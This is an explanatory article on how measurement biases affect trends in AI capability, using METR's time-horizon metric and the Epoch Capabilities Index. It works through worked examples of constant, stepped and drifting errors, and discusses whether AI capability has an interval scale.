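# Measurement errors that distort AI progress trends and errors that only shift levels

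## How AI capability is tracked over time

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by testing successive models and plotting the results against the models' release dates. The height of a point is the level, meaning how capable that model appears to be. The slope of a line through the points is the rate of progress, and a steepening slope means progress is accelerating.

All the tests contain errors, but the trend can still be right if every result is wrong by the same factor. For example, if three successive models can handle tasks of 10, 20 and 40 minutes and a test gives results of 20, 40 and 80, every level is twice the true value. The growth rate is still correct, because measured and real capability both double from each model to the next. If the test instead gave 10, 30 and 90 minutes, the first level would be right, but the series would triple at each step when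 it should double. An error of the same factor for every model is a constant bias, and an error whose size changes systematically along the series is a drifting bias. Noise is random error that averages to zero and widens the uncertainty.

AI capability is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which a model earns a percentage score. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the researcher David Rein explained that models usually start with low scores, then developers improve them until they reach 100%, or a lower ceiling set by mistakes in the test. The benchmark is then saturated and can no longer separate the strongest models. A test that is far too hard cannot separate weak models from very weak ones, because they all score zero. Each benchmark therefore gives useful readings for only a short time, so a trend over many years needs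 a common scale, such as METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do on their own. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.) introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

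The method starts from a task suite, the set of tasks on which evaluators test models. The original suite had 170 tasks, most of them involving software. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as guessing which of four files contains a password. METR wrote these tasks, called SWAA, so that it could also measure weak early models such as GPT-2. Another 97 came mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take a person from a minute to around 30 hours. One of these tasks is to write a script that converts a data file from one format to another, which takes a person 56 minutes. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are research-engineering problems that take about eight hours each. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

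METR then times people on the tasks. For all but the shortest tasks, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, puts them in the same computing environment as the models, and pays bonuses for success and for speed. The human baseline is the time a successful attempt takes, or the geometric mean of the times if several people succeed. The geometric mean keeps a single slow worker from dominating the figure; for example, times of one hour and four hours give a baseline of two hours. Where METR has no usable baseline, it uses an expert's estimate. This applies to 29% of the 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

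Models then attempt the tasks through a scaffold, software that lets them use tools and work in steps, because a language model alone only produces text. METR's basic scaffold gave models a command line and a way to run Python code. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work evaluators do to get its best performance by adjusting prompts and tools or by allowing more computing and more retries. In the 2025 study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models and made at most minor changes for the rest. Contamination can also raise scores, because a model can answer from memory if the test questions or answers were in its training data. METR keeps most of its tasks private partly to prevent this. Each model attempts each task several times (eight in the original study, six under the later procedure), and each run counts as a pass or a fail.

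A curve turns the passes and fails into one number. For each model, METR fits

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the human time for that task, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates from the results. The function σ is the logistic curve, which climbs in an S shape from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, governs how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Related tasks count for less apiece in the fit, as METR explains: each has a weight of one over the square root of the size of its family, because a model that solves one small crossword will probably solve the next.

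Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. Under the formula, the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a fourfold gap implies a β close to 1. With β = 1, the formula reduces to p = h/(h + t), and the model should complete about two-thirds of half-hour tasks and one-third of two-hour tasks. These averages hide large differences between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

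Release dates come in only at the last step. METR plots each model's horizon against its date and fits the straight line

log h = a + b × (release date).

The slope b is the growth rate, and dividing log 2 by b gives the time it takes the fitted horizon to double. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were still rising fast and were becoming harder to measure. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the method.

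Suppose a test multiplies every model's horizon by the same constant c. Since log(ch) = log c + log h, the regression's intercept a rises by log c and its slope b doesn't change. In their data, Kwa and colleagues saw that tasks of equal length for humans vary widely in difficulty for models. A suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon together, so the researchers trusted the slope more than any single horizon. Similarly, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that assumptions that changed the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 changed the doubling times by less than 10%.

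### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people is expensive, and METR's suite covers little besides software work. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, does not use human times. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts scores from 41 ordinary benchmarks on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approach, which resembles item response theory, statistical methods that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

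The result for each model is a latent ability score, a single number inferred from its results on items of differing difficulty. Nobody observes this number directly. Epoch AI assumes that every model has a capability C, that every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

This is the same S-curve that METR uses, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of the time a task takes humans. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of about 145. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty much better, but its scores level off sooner.

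Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, because it knows none of them in advance. This is possible because some models have taken more than one test. Suppose an old model scored 60% on an easy test and a new model scored 40% on a hard one. Those two scores aren't enough to tell which model is better. But if a third model scored 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one, the second test must be much harder, and the new model is well ahead of the old one. The third model is an anchor, something two measurements share that lets evaluators compare them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and found the best-fitting values by least squares. The current index uses a Bayesian model, which also gives a range of plausible values for each capability.

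Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero of the scale is a convention. The size of a point is also a convention, and Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 160 means only that a model is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A constant bias disappears on this scale because the scale has no true zero.

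This fit doesn't use release dates either, but the capability of the best models still rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They also compared their scores with METR's results and found that capability closely follows the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Steady gains on the index therefore correspond to steady doublings of the horizon.

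The method assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not quite true, since several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index, and many of the scores come from outside evaluators who used different scaffolds for different models.

### Which uses need the level and which need the rate

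Some decisions depend on a model's current level of capability. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. Anyone applying such a policy has to know whether a model has already passed a threshold, and a constant bias can make that judgment wrong. If a task suite makes every horizon appear twice as long as it is, a model with a true horizon of 15 hours will appear to have passed a 24-hour threshold, even if the measured doubling time is correct.

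Saturation makes the level even harder to estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) reported that METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate of one doubling every 212 days.

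METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed one possible cause of faster AI progress, the use of AI to do AI research. If this automation makes models improve faster, the trend line should steepen, whatever its starting level. Epoch AI tested whether such a change could be detected in simulated data, and reliably found a twofold speed-up within two to three months. A constant measurement bias would not affect this kind of test, but a bias that drifts over time could produce a false alarm or hide a real speed-up.

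Forecasting when a model will pass a threshold requires both a starting level and a rate, but the rate matters far more for distant thresholds. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about eight doublings away, so it would be reached 4.8 years after o1's release. If the true doubling time were twice as long, that date would be another 4.8 years later, whereas if o1's true horizon were half as long, the one extra doubling needed would add only 0.6 years.

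Over a short period, the two errors affect a forecast by about the same amount. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and at a little under two doublings a year it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. Because the forecast covered only about two doublings, a starting level twice too high would have made it twice too high, and so would a doubling time half as long as the true one.

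## Which errors change the measured rate of progress and which change only its level

A measured trend mixes real capability with bias and noise. For a model released at date t,

y(t) = c(t) + b(t) + e(t),

where y is the measured capability, c is the true capability, b is the bias and e is the noise. For time horizons, the convenient unit for all four is the doubling, or the base-2 logarithm of the horizon. A horizon of one hour is then 0, two hours is 1, and 16 hours is 4. A test that makes a horizon look twice as long as it is adds 1 to the result, and it adds the same 1 whether the true horizon is a minute or a day. On another scale the same error might not be constant.

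### The error in the fitted slope

Kwa and colleagues fit their trend by ordinary least squares, the usual method for drawing a straight line through points. The slope of that line is

Cov(t, y)/Var(t).

The covariance, Cov(t, y), shows how strongly the results rise with the release date, and the variance, Var(t), shows how widely the dates spread. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the slope splits into three parts:

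Cov(t, c)/Var(t) + Cov(t, b)/Var(t) + Cov(t, e)/Var(t).

The part with c is the slope that perfect measurements would give. The part with e averages to zero. This leaves

error in the slope = Cov(t, b)/Var(t),

which is the slope of a line fitted to the bias alone. If b is the same for every model, it has no covariance with the date and the error is exactly zero, however large b is.

The overall slope will be right as long as the bias is uncorrelated with the date, even if the bias varies between models. For example, a test could exaggerate horizons most for models in the middle of the series, and equally little at both ends, without changing the overall slope. But the points would follow a curve, and fitting the two halves separately would show faster progress in the first half than in the second.

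More data reduces the error from noise. METR (2026), in a January note on the limitations of time horizons, put the usual uncertainty in one model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If these errors were independent, 12 models came out evenly over 24 months, and the true doubling time was six months, the fitted doubling time would typically fall between about 5.4 and 6.8 months. With 48 models, that range would be roughly half as wide, but a drifting bias would stay the same size. In practice, the slope is more precise than this because much of the uncertainty comes from the task suite the models share and acts as a constant bias.

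### An example over 24 months

Suppose the true horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, reaching 16 hours after 24 months. Developers release many models at even intervals during that time.

If a test triples every time horizon, a true increase from 1 hour to 16 hours over 24 months appears as an increase from 3 hours to 48. Both are four doublings, so the measured doubling time is still six months.

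Now suppose the inflation factor grows by the same percentage each month, from 1 at the start to 2 at the end. The measured series doubles five times, from 1 hour to 32, and the measured doubling time falls to 4.8 months. The final result is too high by a factor of two, a smaller error than under the threefold inflation, but the measured rate of progress is 25% too high.

A sudden change in the error distorts the fitted trend more than a steady drift does. Suppose the test is accurate for the first 12 months and then overstates every horizon by a factor of two, perhaps because the evaluators have adopted a better scaffold. The series again runs from 1 hour to 32 hours, but the fitted doubling time is about 4.4 months. This is because a least-squares line depends on all the points, and the step raises every point in the second half by a full doubling, whereas the steady drift raises most of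 them by less.

A general formula covers steps of any size and position. Let d be the size of the step in doublings, T the length of the window, and p the fraction of the window that has passed when the step occurs. A share p of the models comes before the step and a share 1 − p comes after it. The average dates of these two groups are always T/2 apart, so the covariance between date and bias is

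p(1 − p) × (T/2) × d.

Evenly spaced dates have a variance of T²/12. Dividing one by the other gives

error in the slope = 6dp(1 − p)/T.

In the example, d is 1, p is one half and T is 24 months, so the error is 0.0625 doublings a month. Adding this to the true rate of 0.167 gives 0.229, or one doubling every 4.4 months.

The product p(1 − p) is largest in the middle of the window and shrinks towards either end. A twofold step after only 10% of the window, or after 90%, would give a doubling time of 5.3 months. A step between about 21% and 79% of the way through distorts the slope more than a steady drift of the same total size. A longer window reduces the distortion, because T is in the denominator. If the series had covered 72 months at the same true rate, a twofold step halfway through would have reduced the measured doubling time only to 5.3 months.

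### How different biases affect level, rate and acceleration

The table assumes that each bias inflates the results and that the trend is a straight line on the logarithmic scale. A bias that deflates the results has the opposite effects.

| Form of the bias | Level | Rate | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Too high by the same factor throughout | Correct | Correct |
| One-off step | Correct before the step, too high after it | Too high in any window that contains the step | False speed-up around the step, then a false slowdown |
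| Steady drift with date | Further off with each model | Too high by a fixed amount | No false speed-up |
| Drift that levels off | Further off until the drift stops, then too high by a constant factor | Too high during the drift, then correct | False slowdown when the drift stops |
| Proportional to capability | Further off as capability grows | Multiplied by a constant | No false speed-up, but a real one appears larger |

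A single slope fitted to the whole period often cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose the inflation grows from nothing to twofold during the first 12 months of the example and then stays there, as it might if developers' training data gradually absorbed a set of leaked test questions. The fitted doubling time over the 24 months is 4.8 months, the same as with the steady drift. But fitted separately, the first year has a doubling time of four months and the second has one of six, so an analyst would report a slowdown that never happened. If the drift started at month 12 instead, the overall doubling time would still be 4.8 months, but progress would appear to accelerate, with the doubling time falling from six months to four.

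Steps can also look like acceleration. Suppose the twofold step comes at month 18. Fitting the first year's models gives the correct doubling time of six months, but fitting the second year's gives 3.4 months. Once there are enough models from after the step, an analyst can remove this false acceleration by fitting those alone, which recovers the six-month figure. This doesn't work for a drift that continues, because there is no later period without it.

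Errors proportional to capability come from faults in the tasks. For example, if evaluators overestimate how long the hardest tasks take people, this mainly inflates the results of models strong enough to complete them. If the bias equals a quarter of the capability gained since the start of the series, four true doublings appear as five, and the measured doubling time is again 4.8 months. As long as real progress is steady, this error produces the same trend as one that drifts with the date.

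A steady drift and a proportional error have different effects when real progress changes speed. Suppose the true doubling time falls from six months to three, so the rate of progress doubles. The steady drift adds the same amount to both rates, so the measured doubling time falls from 4.8 months to about 2.7 and the rate appears to rise only 1.8-fold. The proportional error multiplies both rates by 1.25, so the measured doubling time falls from 4.8 months to 2.4. This correctly shows the rate doubling, although both measured rates are too high.

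### What each error costs a forecast

If a model has a horizon h and the doubling time is D, models will reach a longer horizon H after

D × log₂(H/h).

If the test has inflated h by a constant factor k, the forecast leaves out log₂(k) of the doublings that still have to happen, so it is too early by D × log₂(k). This error is the same however distant the threshold H is. A tenfold inflation is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by 23 months at a doubling time of seven months, and by 12 months at the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which shifts the date by about one to two months at the faster pace.

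An error in the rate distorts a forecast more the further away the threshold is. In the 24-month example, the constant threefold inflation makes every forecast 9.5 months too early. The steady drift to twofold inflation has about the same effect on the forecast for a 167-hour horizon (one working month), making it 8.9 months too early. Beyond about 240 hours, the drift causes the larger error, even though it has never exceeded a factor of two. For a 2,000-hour horizon, roughly a working year, it makes the forecast 13 months too early.

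*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's data with a Bayesian model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The post argues that METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate on a random task more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length and 0.8 minutes on a random task. That 26-fold gap is 4.7 doublings, which should delay forecasts by about 20 months at the post's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. Both of the post's straight-line forecasts do move 20 months later, from February 2029 to October 2030 for tasks of one month and from December 2032 to August 2034 for tasks of 125 years.

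The post puts the effect on timelines at no more than about a year. That is closer to the result for a curve that steepens over time, where the same gap delays the one-month threshold by 11 months and the 125-year threshold by 10. When growth speeds up, lost doublings take less time to make up.

The tenfold claim is doubtful. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and the author conceded that METR's method does not estimate success on tasks of average difficulty. That dispute does not affect the comparison between straight and steepening trends. Both trends fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts of when models will reach 50% success differ by only 10 months for one-month tasks and by 31 months for 125-year tasks.

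### METR's tenfold-error argument

When METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, Kwa and colleagues argued that steep growth protects forecasts from errors in level. They predicted that in under a decade AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if the absolute measurements were off by a factor of 10. An error of that size, they wrote, would change the arrival time by only around two years. The arithmetic is right, since a factor of 10 is about 3.3 doublings, which take about 23 months at 212 days each. The conclusion also depends on growth being steep, the level error staying near a factor of 10, the measured rate continuing, and the error being the same for every model.

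Kwa and colleagues were fairly confident that the trend was between one and four doublings a year. A tenfold error equals 40 months of progress at the slow end of that range and 10 months at the fast end. Later measurements lie near the fast end, so the part of the argument that relies on a steep trend is stronger than it was in 2025.

However, faster growth also brings the thresholds closer, and the error takes up the same share of the remaining doublings at any speed. The error matters more when fewer doublings remain. OpenAI's o1 was about eight doublings short of a one-month horizon, so a tenfold error in either direction still left that milestone years away. Cotra cited a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, which is only 3.8 doublings short. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the model's release would precede the milestone by 14 months. If its true horizon were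 ten times longer, the wait would be under two months, and if it were ten times shorter, the wait would be nearly 26 months.

Allowing for a tenfold error is reasonable for some choices within software work. On a handful of issues in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so the choice of whose time to count can by itself change a horizon by that much. Other kinds of work need a larger allowance. METR reported in the January note that horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and research tasks. A hundredfold error means a delay of 6.6 doublings, or about 47 months at a doubling time of seven months and 24 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the error, a hundredfold error causes only twice the delay of a tenfold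 one.

**The continued rate.** The 2025 argument does not rule out large forecast errors from a wrong or changing slope. Kwa and colleagues warned of "substantial model error", meaning that they might have fitted the wrong kind of trend. Using only the models from 2024 and 2025 brought their forecast for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years, more than a tenfold error in level would. They had only six models from that period, so they placed much less confidence in the faster trend. Cotra's forecast for 2026 relied on the older trend, and within two months Cotra considered it much too conservative.

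The calculation of a two-year delay implicitly assumes that the tests were wrong by the same factor for every model. Suppose instead that they were accurate for GPT-2 in 2019, but that the error grew until they overstated horizons tenfold by early 2025. Of the roughly ten doublings in the measured trend over those six years, 3.3 would be false, and the true doubling time would be about 310 days, not 212. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon would be six minutes, and a one-month horizon would arrive almost five years later than forecast, compared with two years later if the tenfold error had been constant.

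Errors could also make measured progress too slow. Kwa and colleagues warned that timing only successful attempts may make long tasks look shorter than they are, because people often fail them. Strong models would then appear weaker than they are. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would understate the length of those tasks and have the same effect on the trend. This cannot be tested with the public data.

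Drift has probably changed the rate only modestly over the whole period since 2019. METR points out in the January note that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so even an error that grew with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. If METR had overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, with the error building up evenly in between, the measured rate would be only about 8% too fast. Kwa and colleagues also found almost identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve.

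The case for a constant error is much weaker over short periods. According to the January note, Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so systematic mistakes in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Such mistakes would mainly affect the newest models rather than spread evenly over 13 doublings. For example, if measured horizons rise from 2 hours to 16 while the overestimate grows from nothing to a factor of two, only two of the three measured doublings are real, and the measured rate is 50% too high.

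Small errors also matter more over short periods. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in its curve fitting reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. If inflation of that size built up over six years, a true doubling time of 219 days would be measured as 212 days. If it built up within a single year, a true doubling time of 4.0 months would be measured as 3.6 months.

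Kwa and colleagues found a much larger drift when they compared METR's own tasks with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with annotators' estimates of how long each takes a human. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon 7.8 times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, but for o1, released later in 2024, the ratio was 0.8. They attributed much of the change to annotators underestimating how long the easiest problems take, which made the weaker models look worse than they were. The horizon doubled every 104 days on METR's tasks for 2024 models and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

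The size of the error may still be changing outside test conditions. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times the horizon OpenAI finds in its internal work at 80% success, and that the gap is widening. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would mean that real work reaches a given horizon about 18 months later than forecast. A widening gap would also mean that progress is slower in real work than on the chart, so the delay would grow with the length of the forecast.

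## Why the answer depends on the scale of measurement

An error can be constant on one scale and drift on another. Suppose leaked questions add five percentage points to every model's score on a benchmark. The bias is constant in percentage points, but METR and Epoch AI both fit S-curves, on which equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps in capability. What rises in a straight line with capability on those curves is the logit of the score, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

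logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose models really improve from 50% to 90%, but a leak adds five points to each score, so they appear to improve from 55% to 95%. An analyst who plots percentages sees a gain of 40 points either way and gets the rate right. On a logit scale, which uses the natural logarithm of the odds, the leak adds 0.20 at 50% but 0.75 at 90%, where it raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. The measured gain is therefore 2.74 logits instead of 2.20, so the measured rate is 25% too high.

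The same thing happens with time horizons. In the 24-month example, a test that overstates every horizon by a factor of two is always wrong by one doubling, but its error in hours grows from 1 to 16. A test that adds half an hour to every horizon has a constant error in hours, but its results rise by only 3.5 doublings on the logarithmic scale (from 1.5 hours to 16.5), so the measured doubling time is 6.9 months instead of six.

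In general, if an analyst converts a measurement y to a new scale g(y), an error of b becomes

g(y + b) − g(y) ≈ b × g′(y),

where g′ is the slope of the conversion. The new error is the same for every model only if that slope is the same everywhere, which means that g is a straight line. Converting hours to minutes keeps a constant bias constant. Taking logarithms does not.

### Lewis's equal-interval argument

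Measurement theorists classify scales by the conversions that preserve their meaning. An ordinal scale only ranks things, so any increasing function preserves its meaning. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists ax + b, where a > 0, as the only kind of conversion allowed. A ratio scale also has a true zero. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the Celsius zero is a convention.

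Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim about the speed of progress compares the sizes of gains made at different times, usually at different levels of capability.
2. Comparing those sizes takes an interval scale of capability, on which one more unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere.
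3. Existing measures either only rank models or have equal intervals in something other than capability.
4. Nobody knows how to convert that other quantity into capability, except that one generally rises with the other.
5. The measurements alone therefore can't show how fast capability is growing or whether its growth is speeding up.

Lewis supports this by examining the measures in use. A student who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50% better at math than one who gets four, and the same holds for models' benchmark scores. How much ability a percentage point represents depends on which tasks the designers happened to include. If 60 problems in a 300-problem test can be solved with the same technique, a model that learns it gains 20 percentage points, as many as another model would gain by mastering 60 unrelated problems.

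Elo ratings, which rank chess players from their results, have equal intervals in the sense that the same rating gap always means the same odds of winning. A player rated 100 points above an opponent wins about 64% of the time at any level. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of another measure, Bradley-Terry strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in strength, and it is unclear which description is better. Winning is most of what people mean by ability in a game, but not in other fields. A model that beats another in 999 coding contests out of 1,000 has 999 times the Bradley-Terry strength, but it is not a thousand times better at programming.

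The Epoch Capabilities Index gets its intervals from the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted their data about equally well. Lewis considers this choice minor, since even replacing every model's index score with its rank gives a correlation of 0.97 with the original. The assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching, is a more serious weakness. Without it, benchmark scores determine only the order of the models. In Ho and colleagues' fit, GPT-5 may stand twice as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 stands above GPT-3, although GPT-4's advance over GPT-3 had impressed many people more. They suggested that sparse data on old models might explain this. Lewis attributes the sizes of such gaps to the modeling assumptions.

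Time horizons have a real unit and a real zero, but Lewis doubts that hours measure capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one version update would have advanced AI further than all earlier progress combined. Lewis suspects that the exponential curve comes from people, because the time a person needs may rise exponentially with the difficulty of a task relative to that person's ability. Equal steps in ability would then multiply the length of task a person can manage in a given time. Research on human test-takers gives this some support, because completion times are roughly log-normal and differences in ability act like multipliers.

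The version-update example is a good reason not to treat hours as a measure of capability, but it isn't an objection to using the logarithm of the time horizon, the scale on which METR fits its trend. On that scale, Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5. If Lewis is right about human completion times, the logarithm is also the more natural choice.

### Replies to the argument

Human time is at least a meaningful unit. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) contrasts size and time, which have a clear scale, with latent scores, whose scale is arbitrary. The claim that horizons double every seven months is about the lengths of tasks, so its truth doesn't depend on how length relates to capability. Lewis objects that a task has no length of its own, because a more able person would finish it sooner. But Lewis also expects that timing a different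 group of people would multiply all the times by about the same factor. That would shift the logarithms of the times by a roughly constant amount and leave the doubling time about the same.

A forecast of when models will reach a given score doesn't need equal intervals either. For any increasing function g, a score y(t) reaches a threshold H exactly when g(y(t)) reaches g(H), so the date is the same on every scale. Lewis accepts that extrapolating to a threshold is "fine in itself" but adds that the forecaster still has to show why the threshold matters. For instance, a time horizon of one month does not by itself mean AI can do a month's work in an ordinary job.

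The extrapolation depends on the scale. In the 24-month example, a straight line on the logarithmic scale reaches 64 hours at month 36, while a straight line in hours, drawn through the first and last points, reaches it at month 101. Past results can help the forecaster choose between the two scales, since a series that doubles steadily is visibly curved when plotted in hours. The forecaster needs a scale on which progress has been regular and a reason to expect the regularity to last. The forecast date doesn't depend on whether each step on that scale is an equal amount of capability.

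Measures of AI progress might also gain equal intervals later, as temperature scales did. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers differed in the sizes of their degrees, and physicists resolved the discrepancy only after a long interplay of theory and measurement. Even then, convention plays a part. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that many scales and units rest on consensus rather than ground truth.

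Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, has tried to build a ratio scale for AI ability. Models have to continue a sequence, such as the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. A puzzle's difficulty in bits is the information content of a hint that lets a small reference model solve it, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens that model processes, using the hint that minimizes this total. Each extra bit doubles the computation that a systematic search for the answer would need. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it solves half the puzzles.

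The unit is well defined, but the results still depend on the reference model. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, the fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol falls to one-third at 190 bits and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 94, a ratio of 2.0. With Phi-4, the figures are 178 and 125, a ratio of 1.4. Some of the difference may come from the small number of puzzles, 51 in one case and 38 in the other. Until different reference models give similar ratios, saying that one system is twice as able as another has no firm meaning on this scale. Even a stable scale of search effort would not show how search effort relates to capability in other work.

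### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

Part of the problem is open to direct testing. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in October 2026 and refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In simplified form, their equation is

logit(p) = α − βf(log₂ t),

where p and t mean the same as in METR's formula, α is the ability of the model and β is a slope that all the models share. In METR's version f would be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian made it a spline, a smooth curve built from short pieces joined end to end. They required only that it never fall, so that longer tasks could not count as easier on average. Because every model shares the same curve, it works as a conversion table from human time to difficulty for AI.

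The fuller model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and it accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a half-hour task in this suite is on average not much harder than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires a much smaller increase in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

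A model has a 50% chance of success where βf(log₂ h) equals α, so a given change in α moves its horizon h most where f is flattest. If ability rose steadily, the horizon would grow faster as models entered the flat region and slower as they left it. If the curve were five times flatter in this region than elsewhere, a measurement error in ability that lengthened other horizons by 15% would double the horizons in the flat region. A constant bias in ability would therefore bias the horizon by a factor that changes as models enter or leave the region.

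Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was just a better fit to noise by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Their statistical models scored better on average than a straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the bend matters more for the history of the trend than for comparisons among recent models.

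The bend also does little damage to METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores α, once rescaled, are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The straight-line formula uses tasks of all lengths, so a bend in one part of the range has little influence on it. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on its tasks, even where the labels in minutes are unreliable. However, Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could bend again beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. If it flattened between 16 and 64 hours, models' horizons could double twice with little improvement in ability.

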